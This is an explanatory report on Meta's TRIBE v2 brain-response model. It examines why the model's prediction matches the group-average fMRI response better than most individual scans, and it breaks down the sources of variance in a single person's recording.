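# TRIBE v2 and the single fMRI scan: why a model can match the typical brain response better than one person's recording

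## What did Meta report, and what was compared with what?

TRIBE v2 is an artificial-intelligence model that predicts how the human brain responds to video, sound and speech. FAIR, the AI research laboratory of the technology company Meta, released it on 26 March 2026. Given a film clip or a podcast, the model produces an estimate of what a brain scanner would record from somebody watching or listening. Neuroscientists call any model that runs in this direction, from stimulus to brain response, an encoding model. (A decoding model runs the other way and tries to recover the image or the words from the recording.)

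When many people watch the same film in a scanner, researchers can average their recordings to approximate the typical response to that film. In a result that drew particular notice, the paper accompanying TRIBE v2 reports that the model's prediction resembled this average more closely than most of the individual recordings did, even though the model had not been trained on those people or that film. How surprising this is depends on the details of the comparison.

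### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly. Neurons that become more active draw in fresh blood, and the scanner can follow the change because oxygen-rich blood has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood. Researchers call the resulting signal BOLD, for "blood-oxygen-level-dependent". It is noisy and slow, peaking about five seconds after the activity that causes it. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, heartbeat, head movement and device artifacts are among the things that distort a single scan, which is why researchers average many scans to find a typical response.

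In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) make different people's brains comparable by mapping every recording onto one standard brain surface, a mesh of 20,484 points called vertices. The model also predicts 8,802 small volumes in deeper structures such as the hippocampus, with lower scores. The researchers rescale the signal at each vertex so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within a session. They also remove slow drifts and resample everything to one value per second. A person's hour in the scanner then becomes a table with a column for every vertex and a row for every second. TRIBE v2 outputs a table of the same shape.

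### The release and its claims

Meta called the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" in its announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), and said that it would let researchers test theories without human subjects. The company released the trained model, the code, the paper and an online demo under a non-commercial licence. The comparison with single scans is in the paper but not in the announcement.

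Meta also advertised a seventyfold gain in resolution over similar models. The Decoder reports that TRIBE v2 predicts 70,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), compared with 1,000 for its predecessor, TRIBE v1, which won a 2025 brain-prediction contest against more than 260 teams. The paper's figures imply a gain closer to thirtyfold. TRIBE v2's vertices and deeper volumes add up to 29,286 locations (a total not stated in the paper), while TRIBE v1 predicted 1,000 patches of the brain's surface. The size of the gain does not affect the comparison with single scans.

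Meta listed the paper on its publications page on 26 March, and the preprint is dated 7 May 2026. The headline result did not change between those dates. The abstracts match word for word, and the main numbers match those in The Daily Pac's *Meta Releases TRIBE v2* (2026), a repost of a March article from the technology site MarkTechPost. That article already gave 25 people in training, 720 people overall, and a score near 0.4, double the median person's.

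### What a correlation measures

All the scores in this comparison are Pearson correlations between two time courses. For two series x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

where the sums run over all the seconds t. The result is 1 if the two series rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and −1 if one is a mirror image of the other.

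Subtracting the means removes any difference in level, and dividing by the spread removes any difference in size. Suppose the group average at some vertex runs 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 over five seconds. A prediction of 5.0, 5.1, 5.3, 5.2, 5.0 has a tenth of the swing and a much higher level, but it still scores a perfect 1. A prediction of 0, 0, 1, 3, 2 has the right height but comes a second late, and it scores about 0.26. Real BOLD signals change slowly, so a one-second delay would lower the score much less than it does here. A good score therefore means that the model has the timing and relative size of the ups and downs about right, but it doesn't measure whether the model gets the strength of the response right.

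### The comparison, step by step

d'Ascoli and colleagues ran the test on four existing datasets, none of which they had used for training. People listened to speech in two of them and watched films in the other two.

| Dataset | Stimulus | People | Scanner | Hours of scanning | Hours of stimulus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narratives | spoken stories | 321 | 3 tesla | 146.6 | 4.4 |
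| Le Petit Prince | *The Little Prince*, read aloud | 112 | 3 tesla | 180.2 | 4.8 |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | ten full-length films, one per person | 86 | 3 tesla | 160.6 | 19.4 |
| Human Connectome Project | about an hour of film | 176 | 7 tesla | 178.7 | 1.0 |

Tesla is the unit of magnetic field strength, and a stronger field gives a cleaner signal. The last two columns show that the number of people averaged at each moment varies widely between datasets. Dividing one column by the other (again, a calculation not in the paper) gives around 8 people for the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, 33 for Narratives, 38 for Le Petit Prince, and essentially the whole cohort of well over a hundred for the Human Connectome Project.

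With the Human Connectome Project as the example, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take the recordings of everyone who watched the film. At each vertex and each second, average their values. This is the group average.
2. Run the film through TRIBE v2, in a mode built for people whom the model has never encountered. That mode uses no information about any particular viewer, so there is a single prediction for the film.
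3. At each vertex, correlate the predicted time course with the group average. Pooled over the brain, this gives the group score, which d'Ascoli and colleagues write as R_group.
4. Now take one person out of the cohort, and correlate that person's recording with the average of everybody else's. d'Ascoli and colleagues call the result the person's "group-predictivity"; a plainer name is the one-against-the-rest correlation. Repeat for every person.

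At vertex v, pᵥ is the prediction, yᵢᵥ is person i's recording, ȳᵥ is the average of everyone's recordings, and ȳ₋ᵢᵥ is the average of everyone's except person i's. The group score is the mean over v of corr(pᵥ, ȳᵥ), and person i's figure is the mean over v of corr(yᵢᵥ, ȳ₋ᵢᵥ).

The comparison is between one score for the model and many scores for the people, all measuring closeness to nearly the same average. It does not measure how well the model's prediction matches any single person's recording.

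Figure 3 of the paper plots the results for speech (panel A) and video (panel B). Each dot shows one person's one-against-the-rest correlation. A green bar marks TRIBE v2's group score, and a red bar marks the score of a simpler linear model. Where the green bar is higher than a dot, the prediction was closer to the group average than that person's scan was. A map of the brain's surface beside each chart shows where the scores are high and low.

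### What came out

In all four datasets, the green bar stands above most of the dots. D'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the predictions come closer to the group average than the scans of "most individual subjects" do. The word "most" implies that some people's recordings beat the model, but the researchers do not give the percentage.

The gap was widest on the Human Connectome Project data, where the group score was near 0.4, about twice the median person's score of roughly 0.2. The model therefore scored at least roughly twice as high as half of the 176 people. Meta describes this dataset as the one with the best signal relative to noise: it is the only one from a 7-tesla scanner, and it has the most repetitions of each stimulus. Meta gives the scores for the other three datasets only in the chart.

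Squaring the correlation between two time courses gives the share of the variance in one that a rescaled copy of the other accounts for. At a vertex where the prediction's correlation with the group average is 0.4, the prediction accounts for only 16 percent of the average's variance, and a recording with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent. How much of the 84 percent the prediction leaves unexplained could be captured by any model depends on how much noise is left in the group average. Estimates of that limit are called noise ceilings.

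### Loose ends in the paper

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the human side of the comparison in two ways. In the main text they correlate each person with "the group response", which on a literal reading includes that person. In the figure caption they correlate each person with the average of "the rest of the cohort", as in step 4 above.

Including a person in the group average matters when the group is small, because any recording correlates with an average that contains it. If the recordings of N people had nothing in common, each would still correlate at 1/√N with the mean of all N. For 176 people that is less than 0.08. For nine people, about as many as watched each film in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, it is 0.33, which would be a large boost next to scores of 0.2 and 0.4. Meta probably left each person out, as the caption says, because the caption is the more specific of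 the two descriptions and this is the usual practice. If Meta did leave each person in, that raised the people's scores, and the model's lead is more impressive than it looks. Leaving each person out gives the model a much smaller advantage, since the model is compared with an average over everybody and each person with an average over one fewer.

Readers also have to guess how R_group is pooled across the brain, because the methods section cited for its details describes the model's architecture and gives no formula for the score. The authors compute their ordinary scores by taking a correlation in each parcel (a patch of neighbouring vertices) and averaging over the parcels, and they presumably compute R_group the same way. If so, 0.4 is a mean over the brain, with some regions well above it and others well below.

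The number of Human Connectome Project participants is 176 in the table of datasets but 167 in the methods section. The 167 looks like 176 with two digits swapped. The table lists 704 sessions, which is exactly four each for 176 people, and the total of 262 film viewers in the methods section only adds up with 176.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

The Decoder's article correctly says that TRIBE v2 matches the typical response better than "most individual subjects", but its opening lines say the model often does this "better than any single person's scan". People repeat the opening version, which turns a claim about most subjects into a claim about all of them.

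A newsletter article, *Meta Open-Sources TRIBE v2*, went much further, saying that the model "functionally outperforms physical fMRI scans". The comparison cannot show this, because the model was scored against an average of fMRI scans. The model matched that average better than a single scan from one typical participant did. A laboratory that has scanned 176 people already has the average itself, which the model's prediction only approximates, at a correlation of about 0.4.

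Researchers rarely scan a person for that purpose, and the group average is not any individual's true response. Someone whose brain reacts to a film in an unusual way would correlate poorly with the average of the others even in a perfect scanner. Neuroscience News, in *Meta's TRIBE AI*, blurs the distinction between individual and average responses by crediting the model with accurate predictions of "the brain activity of new individuals". In the mode that d'Ascoli and colleagues used here, the model makes the same prediction for any two new people who watch the same film, however different their brains are.

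The most widespread error concerns the training data. The Decoder and the newsletter both have the model training on 720 people, and heise, in *Meta FAIR*, has it training with more than 700 people and over 1,115 hours of material. Those are the totals for training and testing together. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on 25 people, who supplied 451.6 hours of scanning, and tested it on 695 others, who supplied 666.1 hours. The mistake is easy to make, since the abstract speaks of "leveraging" a dataset of 720 people and the announcement uses much the same words. Even Meta's own researchers write this way: Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, describe the model as "pretrained on more than 1000 hours" of fMRI, which fits the combined total and not the training share. (In a separate experiment d'Ascoli and colleagues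 did go on to train the model further on half of each new person's data, but the comparison with single scans comes before that step.)

Of these errors, the claim that TRIBE v2 trained on the 695 test participants would most undermine the result if it were true. The model could then have learned their average response to those very films and stories, so matching that average better than their individual scans did would mean very little. TRIBE v2 trained on 25 other people, who had watched and listened to other things.

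## How does TRIBE v2 predict the response of a typical brain?

In TRIBE v2, three existing AI models turn a film or podcast into lists of numbers, and a smaller network turns those numbers into predicted brain activity. Meta trained the smaller network on the scans of those 25 people but kept the three existing models "frozen", meaning it did not adjust them to brain data. D'Ascoli and colleagues needed a day on 128 graphics processors to compute the numbers, but less than a day on a single processor to train the smaller network.

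### From a film clip to numbers

Suppose that a minute into a film a door slams and a woman asks, "Who's there?" TRIBE v2 works through the film in half-second steps, and at each step it combines the outputs of the three frozen models:

- V-JEPA 2, a video model, takes in 64 frames spanning the last four seconds, so at this step the frames show the door closing.
- Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, takes in the soundtrack in 60-second chunks. Its output for the slam can draw on the whole chunk, including sounds that come later.
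- Llama 3.2, a language model, takes in each word of the transcript along with the 1,024 words before it, so the numbers for "there" depend on the dialogue leading up to it.

Each output is a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes get similar embeddings, and so do similar sounds and sentences. This is why a network trained on one set of films can make predictions for another. For example, a slammed door in a new film gets an embedding close to those of slammed doors in the training material.

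The frozen models process their input in many layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. D'Ascoli and colleagues average the lists within groups of layers, to keep both simple and more abstract features, and compress the result to 384 numbers per model. For video, they also average over the whole picture, which discards where things are in the frame. Joining the three models' lists end to end gives 1,152 numbers for every half-second of film.

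A podcast has no pictures, so the network receives zeros in place of the video numbers. Meta prepared it for such gaps by blanking out each type of input at random 30 percent of the time during training, always leaving at least one. *RABBiT* (2026), which presents a rival model for speech, notes that TRIBE v2 has therefore been trained on zeros, but that its training is still aimed at input that combines pictures, sound and words. That may make TRIBE v2's predictions somewhat worse on the two test datasets in which people only listened.

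### From numbers to the brain's surface

The trained network is mainly a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It has eight layers and processes 100 seconds of film at a time, divided into 200 half-second steps. Each step can use information from every other step, so the prediction for the slammed door can reflect the silence before it. The network then reduces the 200 steps to 100 to match the processed scans, which have one value per second. A final layer computes the signal at each vertex as a weighted sum of the numbers for that second.

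Blood flow responds slowly, so d'Ascoli and colleagues pair every 100 seconds of scan with the 100 seconds of film that began five seconds earlier. A door that slams at 60 seconds in the film lines up with the scan at 65 seconds. The shift corrects only for the typical delay. The BOLD response to a brief event also spreads over many seconds, and the transformer has to learn that spread from the data. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a guide to using the model within a larger toolkit, therefore warns against matching each predicted second to a single second of the stimulus.

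The simpler linear model in Meta's comparison uses the same frozen models and five-second shift as TRIBE v2, but replaces the transformer with a weighted sum over nine consecutive time points.

### TRIBE v1 and the Algonauts competition

Most of this design comes from TRIBE v1. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) used the same three kinds of input and an eight-layer transformer, but trained on only four people. The model won Algonauts 2025, the brain-prediction contest it was built for.

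The final round used films unlike the training material, and on these TRIBE v1 reached a mean correlation of 0.2146, against 0.2096 for the runner-up. These are correlations with individual people's recordings, so they are not comparable with the group score of about 0.4. On new episodes of *Friends*, the series that made up most of the training data, TRIBE v1 had scored 0.3195. On a silent Charlie Chaplin film it managed 0.1686. The winning entry combined the predictions of 1,000 separately trained copies of the network. (A table in the TRIBE v2 paper credits the win to TRIBE v2, but the scores in it are those of TRIBE v1, and the main text correctly credits "an earlier iteration".)

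When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a separate TRIBE v1 network for each of the four people, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. Other people's scans therefore helped the network predict a given person's, which would not happen if their responses had little in common. Removing the transformer had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.23.

TRIBE v1 could predict responses only for the four people it was trained on, because it had a separate final layer for each of them. TRIBE v2 needed a way to predict responses for other people.

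### The unseen-subject layer

In TRIBE v2, too, each of the 25 training participants has their own final layer. It maps 1,152 numbers to 20,484 vertices, so it has about 23.6 million weights per person. This layer can capture, for instance, that one participant's face-responsive area lies slightly further forward than another's. All participants share the transformer. The paper also mentions a learned label for each person at the transformer's input, but the released model doesn't use it.

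A new person has no such layer, so D'Ascoli and colleagues added an "unseen subject" layer that all participants share. During training, with a probability of 10 percent, the network bypasses the participant's own layer and predicts through the shared one. Meta's code documentation page *neuraltrain.models.common.SubjectLayers* describes the same technique as swapping the participant for a shared "dropout subject".

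When this happens, the network still has to match a participant's real recording. But the common layer is trained on recordings from all 25 people, with no information about which person each one came from.

The common layer trains on a new random tenth of the data in each pass, and the network makes up to 15 passes through the training material. Over 15 passes, any given stretch of recording has about a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of reaching the common layer at least once. The transformer that feeds this layer learns from all of the data.

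Meta used the common layer for the comparison with single scans. According to the instructions that accompany the code, *TRIBE v2*, the output is a prediction for the "average" subject. The word "average" is justified by how Meta trained the network.

### Why squared error leads to the mean

During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the recordings. Suppose three people watch the door slam, and their responses at some vertex are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The common layer has to give a single number for all three. If it gives 1.0, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.04, for a total of 0.44. If it gives 0.4, the total is 0.80. The total is lowest, at 0.32, when the layer gives 0.8, the mean of the three responses.

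This holds for any set of responses. For N people with responses yᵢ and mean ȳ, the total squared error of a guess g is

Σ(yᵢ − g)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + N(g − ȳ)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the people around their own mean, which no guess can change. The second is zero when g equals ȳ and positive otherwise. (If Meta had used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the best guess would have been the median.)

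The same argument applies to noise. Let m be the mean response to a moment of film, and let e be everything else in a recording, such as heartbeat and scanner noise, which averages zero whatever is on the screen. The expected squared error of a prediction p is then (p − m)² plus the variance of e. Noise makes the error larger, but the best prediction is still m. This holds only for noise unrelated to the film. If a sudden scare makes most viewers flinch, their head movements distort the recordings at a predictable moment, and the network can learn that distortion as if it were part of the brain's response.

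With limited data, the network can only approximate m. At most four of the training participants watched any given episode of *Friends*, and the mean of four noisy recordings is still noisy. But the network uses the same weights for every moment, and faces and voices recur thousands of times over hundreds of hours, with different noise each time. The network therefore in effect averages over similar moments as well as over people. A network this large could also memorise the noise in its training recordings. To guard against this, d'Ascoli and colleagues held back about a tenth of the films and stories and stopped training once the score on those no longer improved.

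The squared-error penalty also keeps the predictions small. Where the stimulus explains little of what the scanner records, the best guess stays close to zero, the mean of the rescaled signal. This doesn't lower the model's score in the comparison with single scans, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the fluctuations.

TRIBE v2 predicts the brain response from the film alone, so it isn't removing noise from anyone's scan. Averaging two scans of the same person would cancel some of the noise, because the noise differs from scan to scan. Running TRIBE v2 twice on the same film wouldn't reduce its errors, because it would make the same prediction both times.

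### Whose average is it?

The network approximates the mean of its training recordings, which come from four datasets. The last two columns of the table were calculated by division for this report and are not figures from the paper.

| Dataset | Stimulus | People | Hours of scanning | Hours per person | Share of hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courtois NeuroMod | six seasons of *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 | 67.2 | 59.5% |
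| LeBel 2023 | stories from the podcast *The Moth* | 8 | 85.8 | 10.7 | 19.0% |
| BOLD Moments | 1,102 three-second clips, with sound but no speech | 10 | 61.9 | 6.2 | 13.7% |
| Wen 2017 | about three hours of silent video clips | 3 | 35.2 | 11.7 | 7.8% |

D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on a few heavily scanned people partly because earlier research had found that such data produce better models. They kept the datasets with many briefly scanned people for testing, since a reliable group average requires a lot of people.

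If every hour of recording counts equally, each person's influence is proportional to their hours, and four volunteers supply almost 60 percent of the total. In the slammed door example, suppose the person with the response of 1.2 contributes ten times as many recordings as each of the other two. The best single guess then rises from 0.8 to 1.1. In the real data, a Courtois NeuroMod participant supplied about 11 times as many hours as a BOLD Moments participant. The true weights may be somewhat different, because the list of files in *TRIBE v2* includes a "subject weighting" tool that the paper does not explain.

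The prediction also depends on the type of stimulus, because the four groups watched or listened to different things. The best squared-error prediction for a given type is the mean response of the people who received it. For a feature film with dialogue, those are the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers, and for a spoken story they are mainly the eight podcast listeners. The other participants still influence the prediction, because everyone's data are used to train the same transformer and common layer, but TRIBE v2's "typical" film viewer probably reflects mostly the four NeuroMod volunteers.

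Scanning these four people for longer would reduce the noise in their data but wouldn't make them more representative. If all four happened to respond to music in an unusual way, the network would learn that as the normal response. The group score is some reassurance that they aren't very unusual, since predictions that rely so heavily on their data would otherwise be unlikely to reach a correlation of about 0.4 with the average response of 176 other people.

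### Slow drifts

D'Ascoli and colleagues removed slow drifts from the recordings, in which the signal gradually rises or falls over several minutes for reasons unrelated to the film. These drifts were especially marked in the podcast and silent-video datasets. Two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if their second-to-second changes are unrelated.

When the researchers left the drifts in, the network could use them to raise its score in parts of the brain that are otherwise hard to predict. They attribute this to the long window of stimulus the network receives. Presumably 100 seconds of a story contain clues to how far along the story is, and therefore to how far the signal has drifted. Removing the drifts lowered the scores considerably, but d'Ascoli and colleagues consider the lower scores a better guide to how useful the predictions are.

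The organisers of Algonauts 2025 had not removed the drifts from the contest data, which is another reason not to compare TRIBE v1's scores with TRIBE v2's. Meta also removed the drifts from the test recordings used in the comparison with single scans, so drift is unlikely to explain the model's lead.

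## Why does one person's scan differ so much from the group average?

In the Human Connectome Project data, the median person's recording correlated at only about 0.2 with the average of everyone else's. Noise is part of the reason. The Decoder gives this popular explanation, calling single scans "inherently noisy" and saying the model's predictions "carry less noise". But a recording can also differ from the average because that person's brain responded differently to the film or did something unrelated to it, and a better scanner would remove the noise but not these differences.

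### Four parts of one recording

Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, describe the signal at one point in one person's brain as a sum of three terms: a response that the stimulus evokes in everyone at the same moments, a response that it evokes in this person with their own timing and strength, and everything else. Their last term combines spontaneous brain activity (their example is thinking about a grocery list) with measurement noise such as breathing and head movement. Those have very different causes, so it helps to split them:

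x(t) = αc(t) + βd(t) + s(t) + n(t)

Here c is the shared signal, d the individual response, s the spontaneous activity and n the measurement noise, while α and β set the strength of c and d. In the scene with the slamming door, the bang activates the auditory cortex of nearly every viewer (c). One viewer, who was once burgled, reacts more strongly than the others every time she sees the scene (d). Another is wondering whether he locked his car (s), and a third takes a deep breath (n).

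If the four parts are unrelated to one another and the recording has a variance of one, their variances add up:

α² + β² + σₛ² + σₙ² = 1

The first term, α², is the shared fraction, r. The recordings of two people watching the same film have only c in common, so if the shared fraction is the same in both, their expected correlation is also r. A correlation of 0.28 therefore means that about 28 percent of the variance in each recording is shared signal.

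The figure of 0.2 for the Human Connectome Project needs different treatment because it is a correlation between one person's recording and the average of 175 other people, in which most of the unshared activity has cancelled out. The shared fraction of the variance is therefore roughly the square of the correlation, or 4 to 5 percent. This calculation is not in the paper, and it treats the whole brain as a single typical location. By this estimate, about 95 percent of the variance in a typical recording is individual response, spontaneous activity or noise.

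### Shared signal

People watching the same film receive the same light and sound, and their brains process them in broadly the same places. In *Intersubject Synchronization of Cortical Activity During Natural Vision*, Hasson, Nir and colleagues (2004) were the first to measure how similar viewers' brain responses are during a feature film. Five people watched half an hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* in a scanner, moving their eyes freely. For each of the 10 pairs of viewers, the researchers correlated the activity at every location in one brain with the activity at the same location in the other. On average, 29 percent of the cortical surface showed a highly significant correlation. The correlation was negligible when five people lay in the dark with their eyes closed for 10 minutes, so the scanner and the data processing did not produce the correlation seen during the film.

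Part of the correlation came from a wave of activity that peaked at gunshots, explosions and surprising turns in the plot, and spread across much of the cortex. After the researchers subtracted that wave, 24 percent of the cortical surface still correlated, and the remaining activity varied by region. In a region that responds to faces, 15 of the 16 highest peaks coincided with faces on the screen. In a region near the top of the brain that nobody had expected to respond to a film, 15 of the 16 highest peaks coincided with hand movements.

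Activity in the supramarginal gyrus, the angular gyrus and the prefrontal areas, all well beyond the first stages of seeing and hearing, consistently did not correlate between viewers. Some of these areas can synchronise under the right conditions, however. In a later study, *Inter-Subject Synchronization of Prefrontal Cortex Hemodynamic Activity During Natural Viewing*, Jääskeläinen, Koskentalo and colleagues (2008) showed 12 people the first 72 minutes of the film *Crash* outside the scanner and the last 36 minutes inside it. They found significant correlations in frontal areas, especially in the right hemisphere, and suggest that the viewers were by then following the plot and emotionally involved.

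The 29 percent is the area that passed a significance test, and a correlation can be highly significant without being large. The best figure for the strength of the correlation comes from a dataset Meta used to test TRIBE v2. In *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli*, Aliko, Huang and colleagues (2020) found significant correlations between pairs of viewers across large parts of the auditory and visual cortex, but the maximum was 0.28, which they describe as similar to earlier work. By the reasoning above, over 70 percent of the variance was unshared even where viewers were most alike.

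How closely viewers' brain responses match depends heavily on the film. In a review, *Reliability of cortical activity during natural stimulation*, Hasson, Malach and Heeger (2010) compared four stimuli using the same scanner, number of viewers and length of recording. An episode of Alfred Hitchcock's television series synchronised the most cortex across viewers, including large prefrontal regions. They put the figure for the Leone film at about 45 percent. An unedited concert video, shot from one fixed position, synchronised less than 5 percent, mainly in early visual and auditory areas. The scanner was no noisier during the concert; the video constrained viewers' responses less. In *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*, Leipold, Rao and colleagues (2026) warn that most studies linking such correlations to personality or diagnosis have nonetheless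 relied on a single film.

Prediction also tends to be more accurate in brain regions where people respond more alike. Xu (2026) found this in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* by fitting models to some viewers and testing them on others, using data that included scans of 154 Human Connectome Project participants watching films.

### Spontaneous brain activity

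The BOLD signal fluctuates even when nothing is on the screen, because neurons are always active and people in a scanner daydream, plan dinner and get drowsy. Lu, Hung and colleagues (2016), in *Influences of High-Level Features, Gaze, and Scene Transitions on the Reliability*, recruited 16 people to watch a clip lasting under six minutes and had to discard the data of three who fell asleep or moved too much.

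It is hard to say how much of a recording is spontaneous brain activity, but an experiment that Hasson, Malach and Heeger describe gives a clue. Viewers watched silent films played forwards and backwards. Their eye movements and the activity in their visual cortex were equally consistent in both conditions. In several higher areas, including the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction, activity was much less consistent when the film ran backwards, but the fluctuations stayed the same size. Scanner noise was presumably the same in both conditions, so other brain activity must have made up the difference. Some of that activity may have been individual reactions to a confusing film rather than spontaneous.

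Xu's results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Adding a person's own recent signal to the model improved its predictions substantially, and the gain tended to be larger in regions where people responded less consistently. Purely random noise could not have helped, because it changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next. But slow noise could have helped, and so could the slow response of blood flow, which makes any BOLD signal resemble its own recent past. In Xu's simulations, a slower blood response kept such predictions accurate for longer.

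Evidence also comes from functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions fluctuates together. *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest* reports that Wang and colleagues found this measure more repeatable when people watched the same film twice (a reliability score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect) than when they rested twice (0.54). We would expect this if watching a film reduces mind-wandering. However, other studies have found similar reliability for film and rest, perhaps because a film is no longer new the second time.

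### Measurement noise

Measurement noise has several physical sources:

- **Thermal noise.** Heat keeps charged particles moving in the body and in the scanner's electronics. Their motion induces small random voltages in the receiver coil, and these differ at every measurement.
- **Heartbeat and breathing.** Each heartbeat pushes blood into the brain and shifts the tissue slightly. The chest's movement in breathing disturbs the magnetic field at the head. Breathing also changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which alters blood flow throughout the brain.
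- **Head movement.** When the head moves by a millimetre, each voxel takes in slightly different tissue. Software can realign the images, but it cannot fully undo the change in signal, which is worst at the brain's edges.
- **Scanner drift.** The hardware warms up and the magnetic field shifts over minutes. Lu and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each recording and subtracted it.

Removing drift can also remove real responses. Nastase and colleagues note that noise dominates the fMRI signal below 0.04 hertz, where each cycle takes more than 25 seconds. Some real responses are also that slow, such as a mood that builds over a long scene.

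No single figure describes how large these sources are, because their mix varies with the scanner, the voxel size and the part of the brain. In *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026) group together thermal noise, the phases of breathing and heartbeat, and changes in the person's mental state. They didn't need to separate these sources, because none of them recur when the person sees the same picture again. To test whether their model had captured real responses, they compared its reconstruction from one showing of a picture with the recording from another, so that noise in the first recording could not raise the score.

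### What a 7-tesla scanner improves

A stronger magnet produces a stronger signal, while thermal noise grows less quickly. The BOLD effect itself also becomes larger. But the noise from heartbeat and breathing scales with the signal, so a stronger magnet amplifies that too. A standard way to write the steadiness of the signal over time is

S / √(σₜ² + λ²S²)

where S is the signal, σₜ the thermal noise and λ the bodily noise as a fraction of the signal. Suppose S is 100, σₜ is 1 and λ is 0.01. The ratio is then about 71. Doubling the signal to 200 raises it only to about 89, and no magnet, however strong, could get it past 100, which is 1/λ.

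Researchers also tend to use the stronger signal to record finer detail. Lu and colleagues used voxels 3.5 millimetres across at 3 tesla, while the Human Connectome Project used 1.6-millimetre voxels for its 7-tesla films. The smaller voxel contains about a tenth as much tissue and so produces less signal, which makes thermal noise a problem again. Averaging neighbouring voxels can recover much of the loss, but it blurs the finer detail.

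*A function-based mapping of sensory integration along the cortical hierarchy* reports how well two measures of the cortex's links to the senses agreed between sessions when the same people were scanned at rest at 3 and 7 tesla. Agreement was 0.996 at both field strengths for one measure, and 0.962 at 3 tesla and 0.965 at 7 tesla for the other. Both measures summarise whole scans, which averages away much of the noise, so the stronger magnet had little left to improve. It has more room to help with second-by-second recordings of brain activity during a film.

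### Individual response

Viewers differ in what they remember, what they find moving and how they interpret a story. They also look at different parts of the screen. Lu and colleagues tracked their viewers' eyes and found that gaze affected activity in the outer part of the primary visual cortex and in the network that controls eye movements, but had only minor effects on how reproducible the responses were in the other visual areas.

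Some individual differences have little to do with perceiving the film differently. Mapping every brain onto a standard surface aligns the folds only approximately, and brain functions don't follow the folds exactly. If one person's face-responsive patch lies a few millimetres from its usual place, the vertex that shows a face response in most people will show something else in this person. Blood vessels also differ, so even if two viewers' neurons behaved identically, their BOLD signals wouldn't correlate perfectly if one viewer's blood flow responded more slowly. Both kinds of difference recur at every viewing, so they count as individual response, not noise.

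### Showing the same film twice

Because the individual response recurs, repeating the film can reveal it. When one person watches twice, the two recordings share both c and d, while the spontaneous activity and noise are different each time. The expected correlations are

- between two people: α²
- between two viewings by one person: α² + β²

The gap between them, β², is the individual response. Whatever the two viewings do not share is spontaneous activity and noise.

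Lu and colleagues compared responses within and between people at 3 tesla. Nine people watched the same silent clip from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* twice. The researchers did not correct the recordings for heartbeat or breathing because they expected these fluctuations not to line up between sessions. Responses were reproducible across almost the whole visual cortex, and more so within a person than between people. Some of the differences between viewers' recordings were therefore stable features of the viewers. The reproducibility depended on the film's content, since no part of the brain responded reproducibly within a person when the researchers scrambled the clip into meaningless patterns with similar low-level features.

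To see why the repeat matters, consider two invented groups of viewers, whose recordings divide up as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared signal | 5% | 5% |
| Individual response | 5% | 45% |
| Spontaneous activity | 30% | 30% |
| Measurement noise | 60% | 20% |
| Correlation with a large group's average | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Correlation between two viewings by one person | 0.10 | 0.50 |
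| Correlation with the average, using a noiseless scanner | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two sets of recordings match the group average equally poorly, and only the second viewing shows how the groups differ. In group A, the scanner causes most of the mismatch, and a perfect one would raise the correlation from 0.22 to 0.35. In group B, a perfect scanner would hardly help, because the viewers respond differently from one another.

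Repeated viewings can't fully separate a person's individual response from noise. Nastase and colleagues point out that people get used to a stimulus, and that some individual reactions come at a different moment each time. Both effects lower the correlation between viewings, so part of the individual response looks like noise. Noise can also look like a response, for example when someone jerks their head at the same scare both times. Repeated viewings also can't separate spontaneous activity from measurement noise, since neither recurs. A second instrument can help with this, because activity that also appears in its recordings is unlikely to be an artefact of the MRI scanner. *Reliability and signal comparison of OPM-MEG, fMRI & iEEG* compares repeated viewings of a film within people, between people and across three recording methods, two of which pick up the magnetic or electrical activity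 of neurons directly.

Each of the four film runs in the Human Connectome Project ends with the same montage of very short clips, so that researchers can check how reproducible the responses are. The montage lasts a little under a minute and a half, with one value per second, so an estimate of reproducibility from a single person would be rough, but the mean over 176 people should be fairly precise. That mean might still understate the individual part of the response to an ordinary film, because unrelated clips have little plot for viewers to interpret in their own way. d'Ascoli and colleagues report no such analysis.

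### Test-retest studies of brain tasks

A larger body of work has scanned people twice while they did a task, such as matching faces or holding back a button press. These studies usually report an intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between one person's repeat scans)

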